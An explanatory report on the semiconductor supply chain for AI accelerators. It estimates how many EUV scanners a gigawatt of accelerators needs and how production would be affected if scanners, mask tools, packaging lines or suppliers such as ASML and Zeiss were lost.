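# How vulnerable AI chip production is to the loss of a few scarce fabrication tools

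## What goes into making an AI accelerator?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples, and AMD and Amazon also design accelerators. All four companies send their designs to contract manufacturers, which print them on silicon discs in factories called fabs. The finest printing depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes for commercial use. Printing also requires photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern of each chip layer, and making these requires other scarce machines. If some of this equipment stopped, how much accelerator output the world lost, and how soon the loss showed, would depend on where the machines sit in the production sequence and how long each stage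 takes.

### From blank wafer to finished package

The research organisation Epoch AI lists three inputs that a frontier AI chip cannot do without: logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

A logic die is the rectangle of silicon that does the calculating. A fab builds dozens of identical dies at once on a wafer 300 mm across, using a given process node, a generation of chipmaking technology with a name such as 5 nm or 3 nm. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a variant of the 5 nm generation, and Google's seventh TPU generation uses 3 nm. Analysts estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes about 90% of the world's wafers at these advanced nodes. Because this is an estimate and may include the older 7 nm node, Epoch AI uses a range of 85% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing the company's revenue from each node by a likely price per wafer.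 For 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025, that is about $8 billion divided by $20,000, or 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. Memory makers produce DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on separate wafers, then stack the dies and wire them together vertically. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. The amount per accelerator has risen fast, from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100 to 288 in its B300. The most advanced DRAM also passes through EUV scanners. ASML's product page for its current model, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, lists leading-edge DRAM as a use alongside 2 nm logic. A shortage of scanners could therefore reduce the supply of both the processors and the memory that accelerators need.

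Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. In TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab whose fine wiring carries signals between them, and the assembly is mounted on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC makes the interposers on wafers too, so the industry measures packaging capacity in wafers per month. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, but the analysts' benchmarks that Epoch AI collects rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Interposer wiring is much coarser than a logic die's, and older lithography can print it. In 2025, advanced packaging and HBM probably limited accelerator output more than logic wafers did, since accelerators took most of the world's supply of both but only around a tenth of the logic wafers.

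Machines probe the dies on the wafer before a saw cuts them apart, then test the finished packages. The early test saves money because when a package fails, the manufacturer has to scrap its logic die and memory too.

Yield is the share of items that pass. Epoch AI puts die yields at advanced nodes at 50% to 85%, lower for larger dies, and the yield of the more mature form of CoWoS at 95% to 99%. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 dies and 70% of them work. That leaves 42 good dies, and if 95% of packages then pass, about 40 accelerators with one die each. An order for 100,000 of them takes

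100,000 ÷ (60 × 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 2,500 wafers,

and a design with two logic dies per package, like Blackwell, would take twice as many. Yield can also cut output while every machine is running. If die yield in this example fell from 70% to 50%, the same wafers would give 29% fewer accelerators.

### How a fab prints a layer

A fab builds a chip from the bottom up, with transistors in the surface of the silicon and many levels of metal wiring above them. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes the cycle that makes one layer. A machine deposits a film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the whole wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A scanner then projects the pattern of a photomask onto the resist at a much smaller size. Baking and developing fix the pattern and remove part of the resist, leaving a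 stencil. Reactive gases etch away the film wherever the stencil doesn't cover it, and for some layers a beam of ions tunes the wafer's electrical properties. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and starts again with the next film.

The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, counts about 70 photomasks for a 3 nm wafer, of which about 20 are for EUV. A wafer needs so many because each distinct pattern requires its own mask. The transistors alone need many patterns, and each level of wiring needs one for the lines and another for the vertical connections to the level below. Where the features are too fine for a single exposure, the fab splits the pattern over two or more masks and prints them one after another, which is called multiple patterning.

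The split between EUV and older machines follows from optics. The smallest feature a scanner can print is

CD = k₁ × λ ÷ NA,

where CD is the critical dimension (the feature size), λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the optics gather) and k₁ is a factor for the quality of the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light with an NA of 1.35, and with k₁ at about 0.27 they reach roughly 38 nm. A standard EUV scanner uses 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33 and, at a k₁ of 0.32, reaches about 13 nm. Fabs reserve EUV for the layers that need it and print the other 50 or so with DUV, which is cheaper. According to ASML, DUV machines still print most of the layers in the world's chips.

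Every wafer has to go through lithography, which Patel estimates makes up about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip. The layers are made in a fixed order, and a 3 nm wafer that has had 19 of its 20 EUV exposures cannot yield working chips until it has had the last one.

### How an EUV scanner works

Air and glass both absorb 13.5 nm light, so an EUV scanner works in a near-vacuum and steers its light with mirrors. According to ASML, a generator shoots out droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second, a weak laser pulse flattens each one, and a far stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light, 50,000 times a second. A curved mirror collects the light while a flow of gas carries off stray tin, and this mirror lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. Each mirror on the way to the wafer absorbs about 30% of the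 light that reaches it, so only about 2% remains after eleven reflections (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). The photomask is one of those mirrors. It and the wafer ride on separate stages that sweep in opposite directions, at about nine times the acceleration of gravity according to Patel, while the light scans a field of at most 26 by 33 mm. The wafer then shifts and the scanner prints the next field, dozens of times per wafer. Meanwhile, the machine measures the next wafer so that it can correct for that wafer's distortions. These corrections improve overlay, the accuracy with which each pattern lands on the ones beneath it. A connection that misses its wire ruins the chip, and Patel puts the tolerance between layers at around 3 nm.

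Overlay also affects whether one scanner can stand in for another. Paul van Gerven reports in the trade magazine Bits&Chips that overlay is 0.9 nm for the NXE:3800E and 1.1 nm for its predecessor, the NXE:3600D. Both figures are for matched machines, meaning two different scanners that print layers on the same wafer. A fab that lost one scanner would rely on that match when it sent half-finished wafers to another.

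Throughput is the number of wafers a machine processes in an hour of work. ASML rates the NXE:3800E at 220 wafers per hour, assuming a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre of resist. Layers that need a higher dose take longer. Patel uses about 75 wafers per hour and doesn't break down the difference. Higher doses probably account for part of it, and for simplicity he also leaves out the gains of newer machines over older ones. An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through the scanner to print one pattern. At 75 wafers per hour, a scanner makes 1,800 passes in 24 hours of work, enough for 90 wafers with 20 EUV layers each. At 220, it makes 5,280 passes, enough for 264 wafers. ASML expects a brighter, 1,000-watt light source to shorten each exposure and raise the rated figure to about 330 by 2030, according to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield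 50% more chips* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

Throughput counts only the hours when a machine can run. Availability is the share of all hours when it can, and Patel puts it at roughly 90% for EUV scanners. At that rate, a scanner runs for 648 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month. At 75 wafers an hour, it makes 48,600 passes, compared with 54,000 if it never stopped. Availability used to be lower. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reports that in 2019 ASML gave an average of about 75% over 13 weeks, or about 85% for customers who put off its updates to their machines. These averages don't show how long each stop lasts, since one three-day stop and 72 one-hour stops both give 90% for the month.

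### The calendar

Turning a blank wafer into finished chips involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months, according to ASML. Epoch AI's summary of 2025 production puts logic fabrication about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging about 8 weeks before. Its more detailed methodology gives 10 weeks for logic, counted from when the finished wafer leaves the fab. The two figures could both be right if the 16 weeks are counted from a point when the wafer's layers are still being built, though Epoch AI does not say so.

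| Event | Main producers | Weeks before shipment (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished logic wafer leaves the fab | TSMC, about 90% | 10 (8–14) |
| HBM goes into the package | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 8 (8–16) |
| Packaging begins | TSMC | 8 (6–10) |

The table shows Epoch AI's central estimates. Wafer testing and cutting take one to four weeks and fill the gap between the first and third events. Packaging, final assembly and final testing take the remaining eight weeks or so. The HBM entry marks only the date by which the memory must be on hand, and a memory fab spends months making it before then.

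Subtracting the 10 weeks from ASML's six months leaves up to about 16 weeks in the logic fab, during which all of the EUV exposures happen. This estimate is rough because the two sources may describe different chips. It still means that a scanner stoppage today would not affect this month's accelerator shipments, because their dies left the fab weeks ago.

Wafers in progress are those a fab has started but not finished. Their number is the wafers started each week multiplied by the weeks each one takes to finish, so a fab that starts 1,000 a week and takes 16 weeks to finish each has 16,000 in progress. If its EUV scanners stopped, the fab could still finish the wafers already past their last EUV layer, but the rest would have to wait.

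There is more stock further down the production line. In January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at production cost. These amounts cover all its products, and GPUs bring in 70% to 80% of its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that about 70% (range 55% to 82%) of the unfinished chips had already reached packaging. The amounts exclude wafers still in TSMC's fabs, because a die enters Nvidia's accounts only when TSMC delivers it.

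## Which tools are single points of failure?

Accelerators would keep shipping for some weeks after a fab's scanners stopped. Supply-chain analysts call this interval the time to survive and compare it with the time to recover, which is how long it takes to restore or replace what was lost. A single point of failure is a part whose loss alone stops the whole system because nothing can replace it in time.

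In discussions of EUV lithography, "single point of failure" can mean that losing one machine would stop a fab, that losing one site would stop an industry, or that losing one supplier would stop growth and repair. One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

### A machine, a site or a supplier

A machine is a single point of failure if it is the only one of its kind in the fab and every wafer has to pass through it. When it stops, wafers pile up in front of it, a problem that a second machine solves.

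A site is a building and everything in it, including machines, power supply, staff and half-finished wafers. A second machine in the same building doesn't help if one event disables both, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. Only capacity at another site helps then, and only after that site passes qualification, the tests required before its chips can be sold. TSMC's dominance in advanced wafers doesn't prove that any one site is a single point of failure, because the company has several fabs.

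The loss of a supplier takes longer to affect production. If ASML closed tomorrow, fabs could keep printing wafers with the scanners they already have. But they wouldn't get the new machines they had planned on, and they would later lose some of the old ones as parts wore out. A second fab with ASML scanners wouldn't help, because it would depend on the same company.

### One scanner among forty

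A large fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV layers each, needs about 40 scanners if each scanner makes 48,600 exposure passes a month (2,000,000 ÷ 48,600 ≈ 41).

Suppose that n scanners can all print the same layers and that the fab uses a share u of their combined capacity. When one stops, the others can carry

(n − 1) ÷ (n × u)

of the earlier load, up to a maximum of 1. With 40 scanners running flat out, the fab keeps 39/40 of its output and loses 2.5%. If it had been using only 95% of its capacity, the other 39 could absorb all the work. A small fab with four scanners at 95% would keep 79% and lose 21%. Output falls to zero only when n is 1.

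The effect of losing a scanner depends on how many scanners can do the same job, which may be fewer than the fab has. Because overlay tolerances are tight, a fab may have qualified only some of its scanners for the most demanding layers. If four of a fab's 40 scanners print a particular layer, losing one removes a quarter of the capacity for that layer until engineers qualify another machine. Every wafer needs that layer, so the whole fab slows down.

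The remaining scanners might also run faster to make up for a lost one. In a fab with 40, the other 39 would have to speed up by only 2.6%. ASML sells upgrades that offer more than that, and in 2025 it brought NXE:3800E scanners already in customers' fabs up to their full rated throughput. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in an interview released with the company's July results that many upgrades are mainly software and take little machine time (ASML, 2026).

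However, chipmakers are already buying these upgrades to raise ordinary output. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades rose 19% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). This suggests that fabs have little idle capacity, so u is probably close to 1 and a large fab that lost a scanner would lose about 2.5% of its output.

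The formula applies only if scanners stop one at a time. Forty machines in one building share a power supply, and all of them run ASML's software. A fault in something they share could stop many at once, and their location would then matter more than their number.

### Four questions for each class of equipment

Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

- How many units are in service, and how many of them can do the same job?
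- How many suppliers are there?
- What could substitute for a lost unit?
- How long would a replacement take?

If many interchangeable units of a tool exist, no one machine is a single point of failure. The tool's supplier is still one if no other company makes the tool and no substitute exists. The longer a lost tool takes to replace, the more harm its loss could do.

| Equipment | Units in service | Suppliers | Possible substitutes | Time to replace | Where a single point may lie |
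|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 250–300 worldwide | ASML | Other EUV scanners; for some layers, DUV with extra exposures | More than a year, plus months of installation | Supplier |
| EUV optics | One set per scanner | Mainly Zeiss | None from another maker | Uncertain | Supplier |
| EUV light sources | One per scanner | Cymer, which ASML owns | None from another maker | Uncertain | Supplier |
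| Mask writers | Few in each mask shop | Very few | Writers in another mask shop | Uncertain | Supplier, perhaps site |
| Mask inspection | Few in each mask shop | Very few | Less sensitive methods; another mask shop | Uncertain | Supplier, perhaps site |
| Packaging lines | CoWoS capacity of 65,000–75,000 wafers a month | TSMC | Other packaging firms or methods, after qualification | Shorter than for a logic fab | Site or company |
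| HBM lines | Many, at three companies | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Another of the three, after qualification | Two to three years for a new fab | ASML, which supplies all three |

For packaging and HBM, the supplier is the company that runs the production lines. The scanner count and the time to build a fab are Patel's estimates.

The two mask rows are the least certain. A mask shop needs far fewer machines than a fab, so losing one matters more. But a finished mask can print many wafers, so the loss would first delay new designs while fabs kept making existing ones.

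Packaging looks easier to rebuild than the rest. Patel says CoWoS is much simpler than making the chips and has shorter lead times. TSMC's growth supports him, since benchmarks collected by Epoch AI show that it expanded its packaging capacity four- to sixfold in two years. The tools seem less exclusive too. ASML shipped its first scanner for advanced packaging in 2025 and claims up to four times the productivity of existing solutions, which implies that packaging firms already had alternatives. A few companies run most of the lines, though, and losing a large packaging site could hurt for months even though no machine in it is especially rare.

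Three companies make HBM, so losing one would leave other sources, but all three buy their EUV scanners from ASML. A halt at ASML would therefore hold back processors and memory together. Memory makers are also taking more of ASML's output. They accounted for 46% of its system sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and in July ASML expected its memory revenue to rise by 75% over the year.

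### How many scanners ASML can supply

ASML sells two families of EUV scanner. Nearly all the scanners in volume production are low-NA machines, with a numerical aperture of 0.33. The newer high-NA machines, at 0.55, print finer features and cost about $400 million each, roughly twice as much as low-NA machines. ASML recorded revenue for four high-NA machines in 2025, all for customers' research facilities. Intel has since started using them in production, and Samsung plans to do so in 2028 and TSMC by about 2030.

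High-NA scanners don't provide a second source, because ASML makes them too, with optics it develops with Zeiss. ASML designs them to share as much as possible with the low-NA family, which should make spare parts easier to manage, but a shortage of a shared part could affect both.

Patel estimated early in 2026 that 250 to 300 EUV scanners were in service. Adding ASML's planned shipments to his figure gives a rough estimate of how many will be in service in the coming years.

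| Year | Low-NA scanners | Status in October 2026 | In service at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Shipped | 250–300 |
| 2026 | About 65 | Expected for the full year | 315–365 |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned, with orders nearly complete by July | 400–450 |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under investigation, perhaps a dozen more | 510–560 |

The last column is based on ASML meeting its plans and no machines being retired, and it excludes new high-NA scanners. The 2025 figure comes from Tom's Hardware. In its July results, ASML (2026) gave a capacity of around 65 for 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating a further 30% for 2028, which gives the figures of 85 and 110. In April, ASML (2026) had expected at least 80 for 2027. It sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of 68 a year, which is in line with the 2026 target.

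By a rough estimate from these numbers, chipmakers would end 2027 with 315 to 365 scanners, about a fifth fewer than planned, if ASML delivered nothing that year but could still service its machines. If the halt lasted through 2028, they would have over a third fewer than planned. The loss of capacity would be somewhat larger, because newer scanners are faster. A model due early in 2027 can process up to 260 wafers an hour, against 230 for the current one. Yet throughout those two years the world could keep producing advanced wafers at roughly the rate it did at the end of 2026.

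Even without a halt, supply is short. On 14 October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). He didn't say how large the gap would be. In July, TSMC had said it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Both statements may be true if TSMC has secured its machines early and the shortage falls on customers further back in the queue. ASML now asks for large down payments and is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030, partly so that early buyers don't take the whole supply.

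The queue makes it harder to replace a lost scanner. Delivery takes more than a year from the date of order, according to Jacob, and installation follows. Patel says ASML builds and tests each scanner in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on many planes, then reassembles it and tests it again, which takes "many, many months". A chipmaker that lost a scanner in late 2026 and had no order in the queue would probably wait until 2028 for delivery, then some months more before it could print wafers.

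A chipmaker that lost a scanner could get a replacement much sooner if another customer gave up its place in ASML's queue. ASML makes 85 low-NA scanners a year, or about one every four days, so a diverted machine would be ready to ship almost at once, and most of the delay would be installation. ASML's customers might agree to make room for one replacement. Replacing 40 scanners would take almost half a year of ASML's output, and other chipmakers would have to give up their own expansion.

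### Parts, engineers and software

A scanner needs its maker's support for as long as it runs. According to ASML, about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all its PAS 5500 machines, introduced in the early 1990s, still work. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronic components, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts, while suppliers ended their support and experienced engineers retired. EUV scanners are far more complex, so keeping an old one running without ASML would presumably be harder.

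ASML's service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its total sales, according to its full-year results (ASML, 2026). The figure doesn't separate repairs, which keep output going, from upgrades, which raise it. But ASML credits much of the strength in these sales to EUV service, which grows with the number of machines in the field.

Some scanner parts wear out and need regular replacement. If the collector mirror in the light source lasted two years on average, a fleet of 250 to 300 scanners would need 125 to 150 replacements a year, about twice as many as went into new scanners in 2026. Repairs could therefore compete with new machines for the same parts. Refurbishment reduces the need for new parts, and ASML reports that it reuses 90% of the parts returned from the field and the factory. But part of the supply of spares then depends on ASML's own workshops.

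The number of field engineers is another limit, because engineers on an urgent repair can't install a new machine at the same time. Fouquet credited ASML's ability to meet rising demand in 2026 partly to its installation teams. If ASML carries out its plans, those teams will install about 110 low-NA scanners in 2028, two and a half times as many as in 2025, while the fleet that needs service roughly doubles.

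The machines also depend on ASML for software, which uses measurements from finished layers to correct the settings for each exposure. ASML says its systems could not print the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without this software.

Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate how many months fabs could run without any of this support, because that depends on the spares each fab holds and on which part fails first. Scanners would probably stop one at a time, and fabs could take parts from the stopped ones to keep others running. ASML's customers would therefore have longer to survive than if they lost a fab.

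### Zeiss and ASML's other suppliers

ASML counts 5,100 suppliers of its own, and Patel puts the total above ten thousand when he includes their suppliers. He divides an EUV scanner into four main parts: the light source, the stage that carries the photomask, the stage that carries the wafer, and the optics. ASML owns Cymer, which makes the light source, so it can direct that work itself. For the optics, it relies mainly on Zeiss, a German company it calls a strategic partner.

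A shortage can also start with a raw material. In 2025 China restricted exports of some rare earth elements used in magnets in ASML's machines. ASML had begun preparing early in 2024, and it reported no material effect on customers. China then suspended the restrictions until 10 November 2026. The episode is mildly reassuring about ASML's planning, but the company had a long warning, and because of the suspension its preparations were not tested for long.

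Sources disagree about whether Zeiss limits the number of scanners ASML can build. Patel thinks it could. Each mirror Zeiss makes has many very thin layers, and a small defect in a layer or in the mirror's curve can spoil it. He estimates that Zeiss makes roughly a thousand mirrors a year, with probably fewer than a thousand highly specialised people, and he doubts it could quickly train more. He also thinks Zeiss planned for too little growth, from about 60 scanners a year to 100, when AI companies' ambitions implied a couple of hundred a year. He says the same thing happens all along the supply chain, with chip designers ordering a little less than AI companies want and each supplier further back planning for a little less again.

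In July 2026 the trade press still described the optics as a bottleneck (Li, 2026, *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck*). But in October Fouquet told investors that ASML's supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor, according to Khaleej Times.

ASML's plans somewhat support Fouquet's account. Patel expected 80 scanners in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, but ASML now aims for about 85 in 2027 and 110 by 2028. If it succeeds, its suppliers will have expanded faster than Patel thought likely. ASML's remedies for the shortfall also fit Fouquet's account, since they would help if the limit lay in its own production halls. The company is trying to shorten assembly times and is building a second campus in the Netherlands, whose first phase should be ready in 2029.

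These are plans, though, and Fouquet was speaking to investors. In April he told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", but six months later he conceded that its supply would fall short in both of the next two years. The two men are also partly talking about different amounts. Zeiss may well be able to supply optics for 110 scanners in 2028 but not for 200 in 2030.

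Spare capacity at Zeiss could help ASML increase scanner production, but it would not protect ASML if Zeiss stopped making mirrors. ASML could then finish only as many new scanners as its stock of optics allowed.

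## How many EUV scanners does a year of AI accelerators need?

The 250 to 300 EUV scanners in service in early 2026 print chips for phones, laptops, ordinary servers and AI accelerators. The share of scanners needed for accelerators depends on how many exposure passes a year's accelerators require and how many passes one scanner makes in a year.

### Passes needed, divided by passes per machine

The number of scanners is

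N = P ÷ (T × A × 8,760),

where P is the number of exposure passes needed in a year, T is throughput in wafers per hour while the machine runs, A is availability and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. To find P, multiply the number of wafers of each kind by the EUV passes each one needs, then add the results.

N is the number of scanners needed if each works on the job all year. Making the same wafers in six months would take twice as many. The formula also assumes that scanners are interchangeable and always have a wafer waiting. Neither is fully true in real fabs, so N is the minimum a fab would need at a given T and A.

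### One gigawatt of Rubin systems

Data centre companies measure AI capacity in gigawatts of electric power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. In March 2026, Patel estimated that one gigawatt of systems built on Rubin, the Nvidia GPU generation after Blackwell, requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV passes, which makes 1.1 million passes, and he puts the total for all three kinds of wafer at about 2 million.

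He doesn't say how the other 900,000 passes divide between 5 nm and DRAM wafers. If a 5 nm wafer takes about 15 passes, the 6,000 wafers account for 90,000, and the DRAM wafers must average nearly five each. Changing the 5 nm assumption barely affects that average, since there are so few 5 nm wafers.

At 75 wafers an hour and 90% availability, a scanner makes

75 × 0.90 × 8,760 ≈ 591,000 passes a year,

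and 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4 scanners. Patel rounds this up to three and a half.

| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes each | Total passes | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 | 1.9 |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 15 (assumed) | 90,000 | 0.2 |
| DRAM | 170,000 | 4.8 (implied) | 810,000 | 1.4 |
| All | 231,000 | | 2,000,000 | 3.4 |

By this estimate, memory takes about 40% of the EUV work, so a calculation that covered only the processors would give just 1.9 or 2 scanners.

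The scanners cost little compared with the data centres that depend on them. Patel estimates that three and a half scanners cost about $1.2 billion and a gigawatt of data centre about $50 billion, and the scanners can print wafers for another gigawatt the following year.

One extra EUV layer on the 3 nm wafers adds 55,000 passes, or about 0.1 of a scanner, while one extra layer on the DRAM wafers adds 170,000, or about 0.3. ASML (2025) told investors on a results call that DRAM makers are adding layers, so the memory part of the estimate will probably grow. Scanner availability has a moderate effect. At the 75% that ASML reported for 2019, the gigawatt would need 4.1 scanners.

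The number of scanners needed depends most on throughput. If a scanner actually printed the 220 wafers an hour that ASML quotes for the NXE:3800E, the same gigawatt would need 1.2 scanners, about a third of Patel's number.

### Why a scanner prints less than its rating

The conditions for the NXE:3800E's rated throughput include the 30-millijoule dose, 96 full fields on each wafer and a clean collector mirror, according to *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML conference slides (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023).

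ASML's published specification for an older scanner, the NXE:3400C, gives a throughput of at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules and at least 135 at 30. At those rates, a wafer takes 21.2 seconds at the lower dose and 26.7 at the higher, so the extra 10 millijoules add 5.5 seconds. If exposure time rises in proportion to dose, about 10 seconds per wafer are spent on other steps, such as moving the wafer between fields. A dose of about 70 millijoules would then slow this scanner to Patel's 75 wafers an hour. Newer scanners have brighter light sources, so it would take a higher dose to slow them as much.

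Fabs raise the dose to even out random variation in how many photons reach each tiny patch of resist. Each EUV photon carries a lot of energy, so a given dose contains few of them, and a patch may by chance receive too few to print properly.

The field count works similarly. The standard 96 full-size fields cover more area than the wafer has, so some hang over the edge. A chip design that doesn't fill the field well needs more, smaller fields, so the scanner has to stop and turn round more often.

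Then there is tin. It builds up on the collector between cleanings and dims the light, and each exposure takes longer as a result.

Rework also takes up passes. When measurements show that a printed pattern is out of position, the fab can strip off the resist, coat the wafer again and expose it a second time, so one layer takes two passes. Test and development wafers also use passes but aren't sold. If these extra passes came to 10% of the total (an illustrative figure), one gigawatt would need 3.7 scanners instead of 3.4.

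Finally, a scanner can be available and still have nothing to do, if no wafer is waiting for it.

According to slides by Maas and colleagues, the best single ASML scanner, an NXE:3600D, averaged just over 2,900 wafers a day for one week in June 2022. ASML rated that model at 160 wafers an hour, or 3,840 a day, so the scanner reached about 76% of its rating in its best week. An NXE:3800E that ran at 76% of its rating all year would make about 1.45 million passes, and one gigawatt would then need 1.4 scanners. The figure of 1.2 is therefore unachievable in practice, and even 1.4 would require every scanner to match the best one.

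Only 51 of the 181 EUV scanners that ASML had shipped by the end of 2022 exposed more than half a million wafers each that year. Some of the others had arrived too late in the year to do so.

The fleet also includes several generations of scanner, each slower than the one after it, and new scanners have not always started at full speed. According to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025), NXE:3800E machines were shipping at their full 220 wafers an hour in the first half of 2025, about two years after ASML finished building the first one.

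### Checks on Patel's estimate

Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells estimates like this one, including models of accelerator shipments and data centres, to institutional customers. This gives the firm a reason to be accurate, because customers would notice repeated errors. But outsiders can't see all of the workings behind its results, and a firm that sells analysis of shortages has some interest in making them sound dramatic.

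In 2018, ASML published a planning rule that one EUV scanner supports about 45,000 wafer starts a month for a single layer, according to Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math*. That is 540,000 passes a year, only 9% below Patel's 591,000, and one gigawatt would need 3.7 scanners. The match suggests that Patel's 75 wafers an hour is a planning figure with the usual losses already deducted. The website's own "generous update" of the rule for faster machines is 55,000 to 60,000 wafer starts a month, which lowers the need to about 3 scanners. Live in the Future is not a strong source, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

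It also gives 20 to 22 EUV layers for 2 nm and up to 25 for some nodes, so Patel's 20 for 3 nm looks reasonable, though perhaps a little low. At 25 layers, the gigawatt would need 3.8 scanners.

The least favourable check is *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023), by Fred Chen, who writes about lithography for SemiWiki. Chen calculated the quarterly increases in ASML's running total of wafers exposed, interpolating where ASML had given no total, and divided each increase by the number of scanners and days. The average passed 1,000 wafers a day per scanner in a couple of quarters, then fell to 904 in the last one, which is under 40 an hour around the clock. At that rate, a scanner makes 330,000 passes a year and a gigawatt needs 6.1 scanners.

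Chen's main explanations are that the scanners either ran at 120 wafers an hour or more but stood idle more than 60% of the time, or were not idle but processed fewer than 40 wafers an hour, perhaps because of very high doses. He also thinks research and development took up a good part of the passes. The count of scanners may have included machines still being installed, which would pull the average down.

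| Basis for throughput | Passes per scanner per year | Scanners per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3800E at its rating, 90% availability | 1,734,000 | 1.2 |
| Best week of an NXE:3600D, kept up all year | 1,059,000 | 1.9 |
| Patel, March 2026 | 591,000 | 3.4 |
| ASML's 2018 planning rule | 540,000 | 3.7 |
| Fleet average, late 2022 | 330,000 | 6.1 |

The last row is probably too high for 2026. Chipmakers are now short of capacity, so their scanners spend less time idle, and the fleet includes many more fast machines than it did in 2022. About three scanners per gigawatt, give or take one, fits the evidence best.

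### Twenty gigawatts a year

Patel expects data centres in the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. At three and a half scanners per gigawatt, that takes about 70 scanners, or 23% to 28% of a fleet of 250 to 300. The share would be about 15% at two scanners per gigawatt and about 30% at four.

The 20-gigawatt figure covers only one country and includes some chips that TSMC made in 2025. It also treats all the capacity as Rubin, although SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin GPUs in 2026, and Blackwell's 5 nm wafers need fewer EUV layers. A quarter of the fleet is therefore only a rough estimate of AI's share of scanner use and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

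Patel forecasts 700 scanners by 2030. At the same ratio of three and a half scanners per gigawatt, they could supply 200 gigawatts of accelerators a year if they printed nothing else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week, which Patel calculates would take about a quarter of the fleet. Patel thinks there would be enough machines for this, though several other companies have ambitions on the same scale.

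Counting scanners understates how fast capacity grows. ASML said in 2025 that its leading customers would add about 30% more EUV capacity than in 2024 with about the same number of new systems, because each one was faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, ASML plans to follow the model due in 2027, rated at 260 wafers an hour, with machines rated at over 300 and eventually 400 or more. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the NXE:3800E's rating. If the 260-wafer machine achieved the same share of its rating, it would print about 89 an hour, and a gigawatt of Rubin would need 2.9 of them.

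### AI's share of the advanced wafers

A quarter of the scanners is far above AI's share of logic wafers in 2025 and far below its share of 3 nm wafers in 2026. The published figures range from 10% to 86%, mostly because they count different things.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025. It starts from the number of accelerators each company sold, adds chips made but not yet sold, converts the total into wafers using die sizes and yields, and divides by a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Twelve percent of that supply is about 400,000 wafers for AI.

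A second, more detailed model puts AI's share at about 10%. In this model, Epoch AI uses a 10-week lag for logic instead of a 16-week one, so it counts supply from later months, when TSMC was making more. It estimates that AI used between 350,000 and 380,000 wafers. The two estimates of AI's use are therefore roughly the same, and the shares differ mainly because the models divide by different supply totals.

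SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) gives much higher shares for the following years, estimating that AI takes just under 60% of the output of N3, TSMC's 3 nm family, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures differ from Epoch AI's in three ways.

They count only the 3 nm node, not 3 nm and 5 nm together. In 2025 most accelerators used the 5 nm family, while Apple's phone and laptop chips took most of the 3 nm output. Adding the large 5 nm output to the denominator lowers any share calculated for 3 nm alone.

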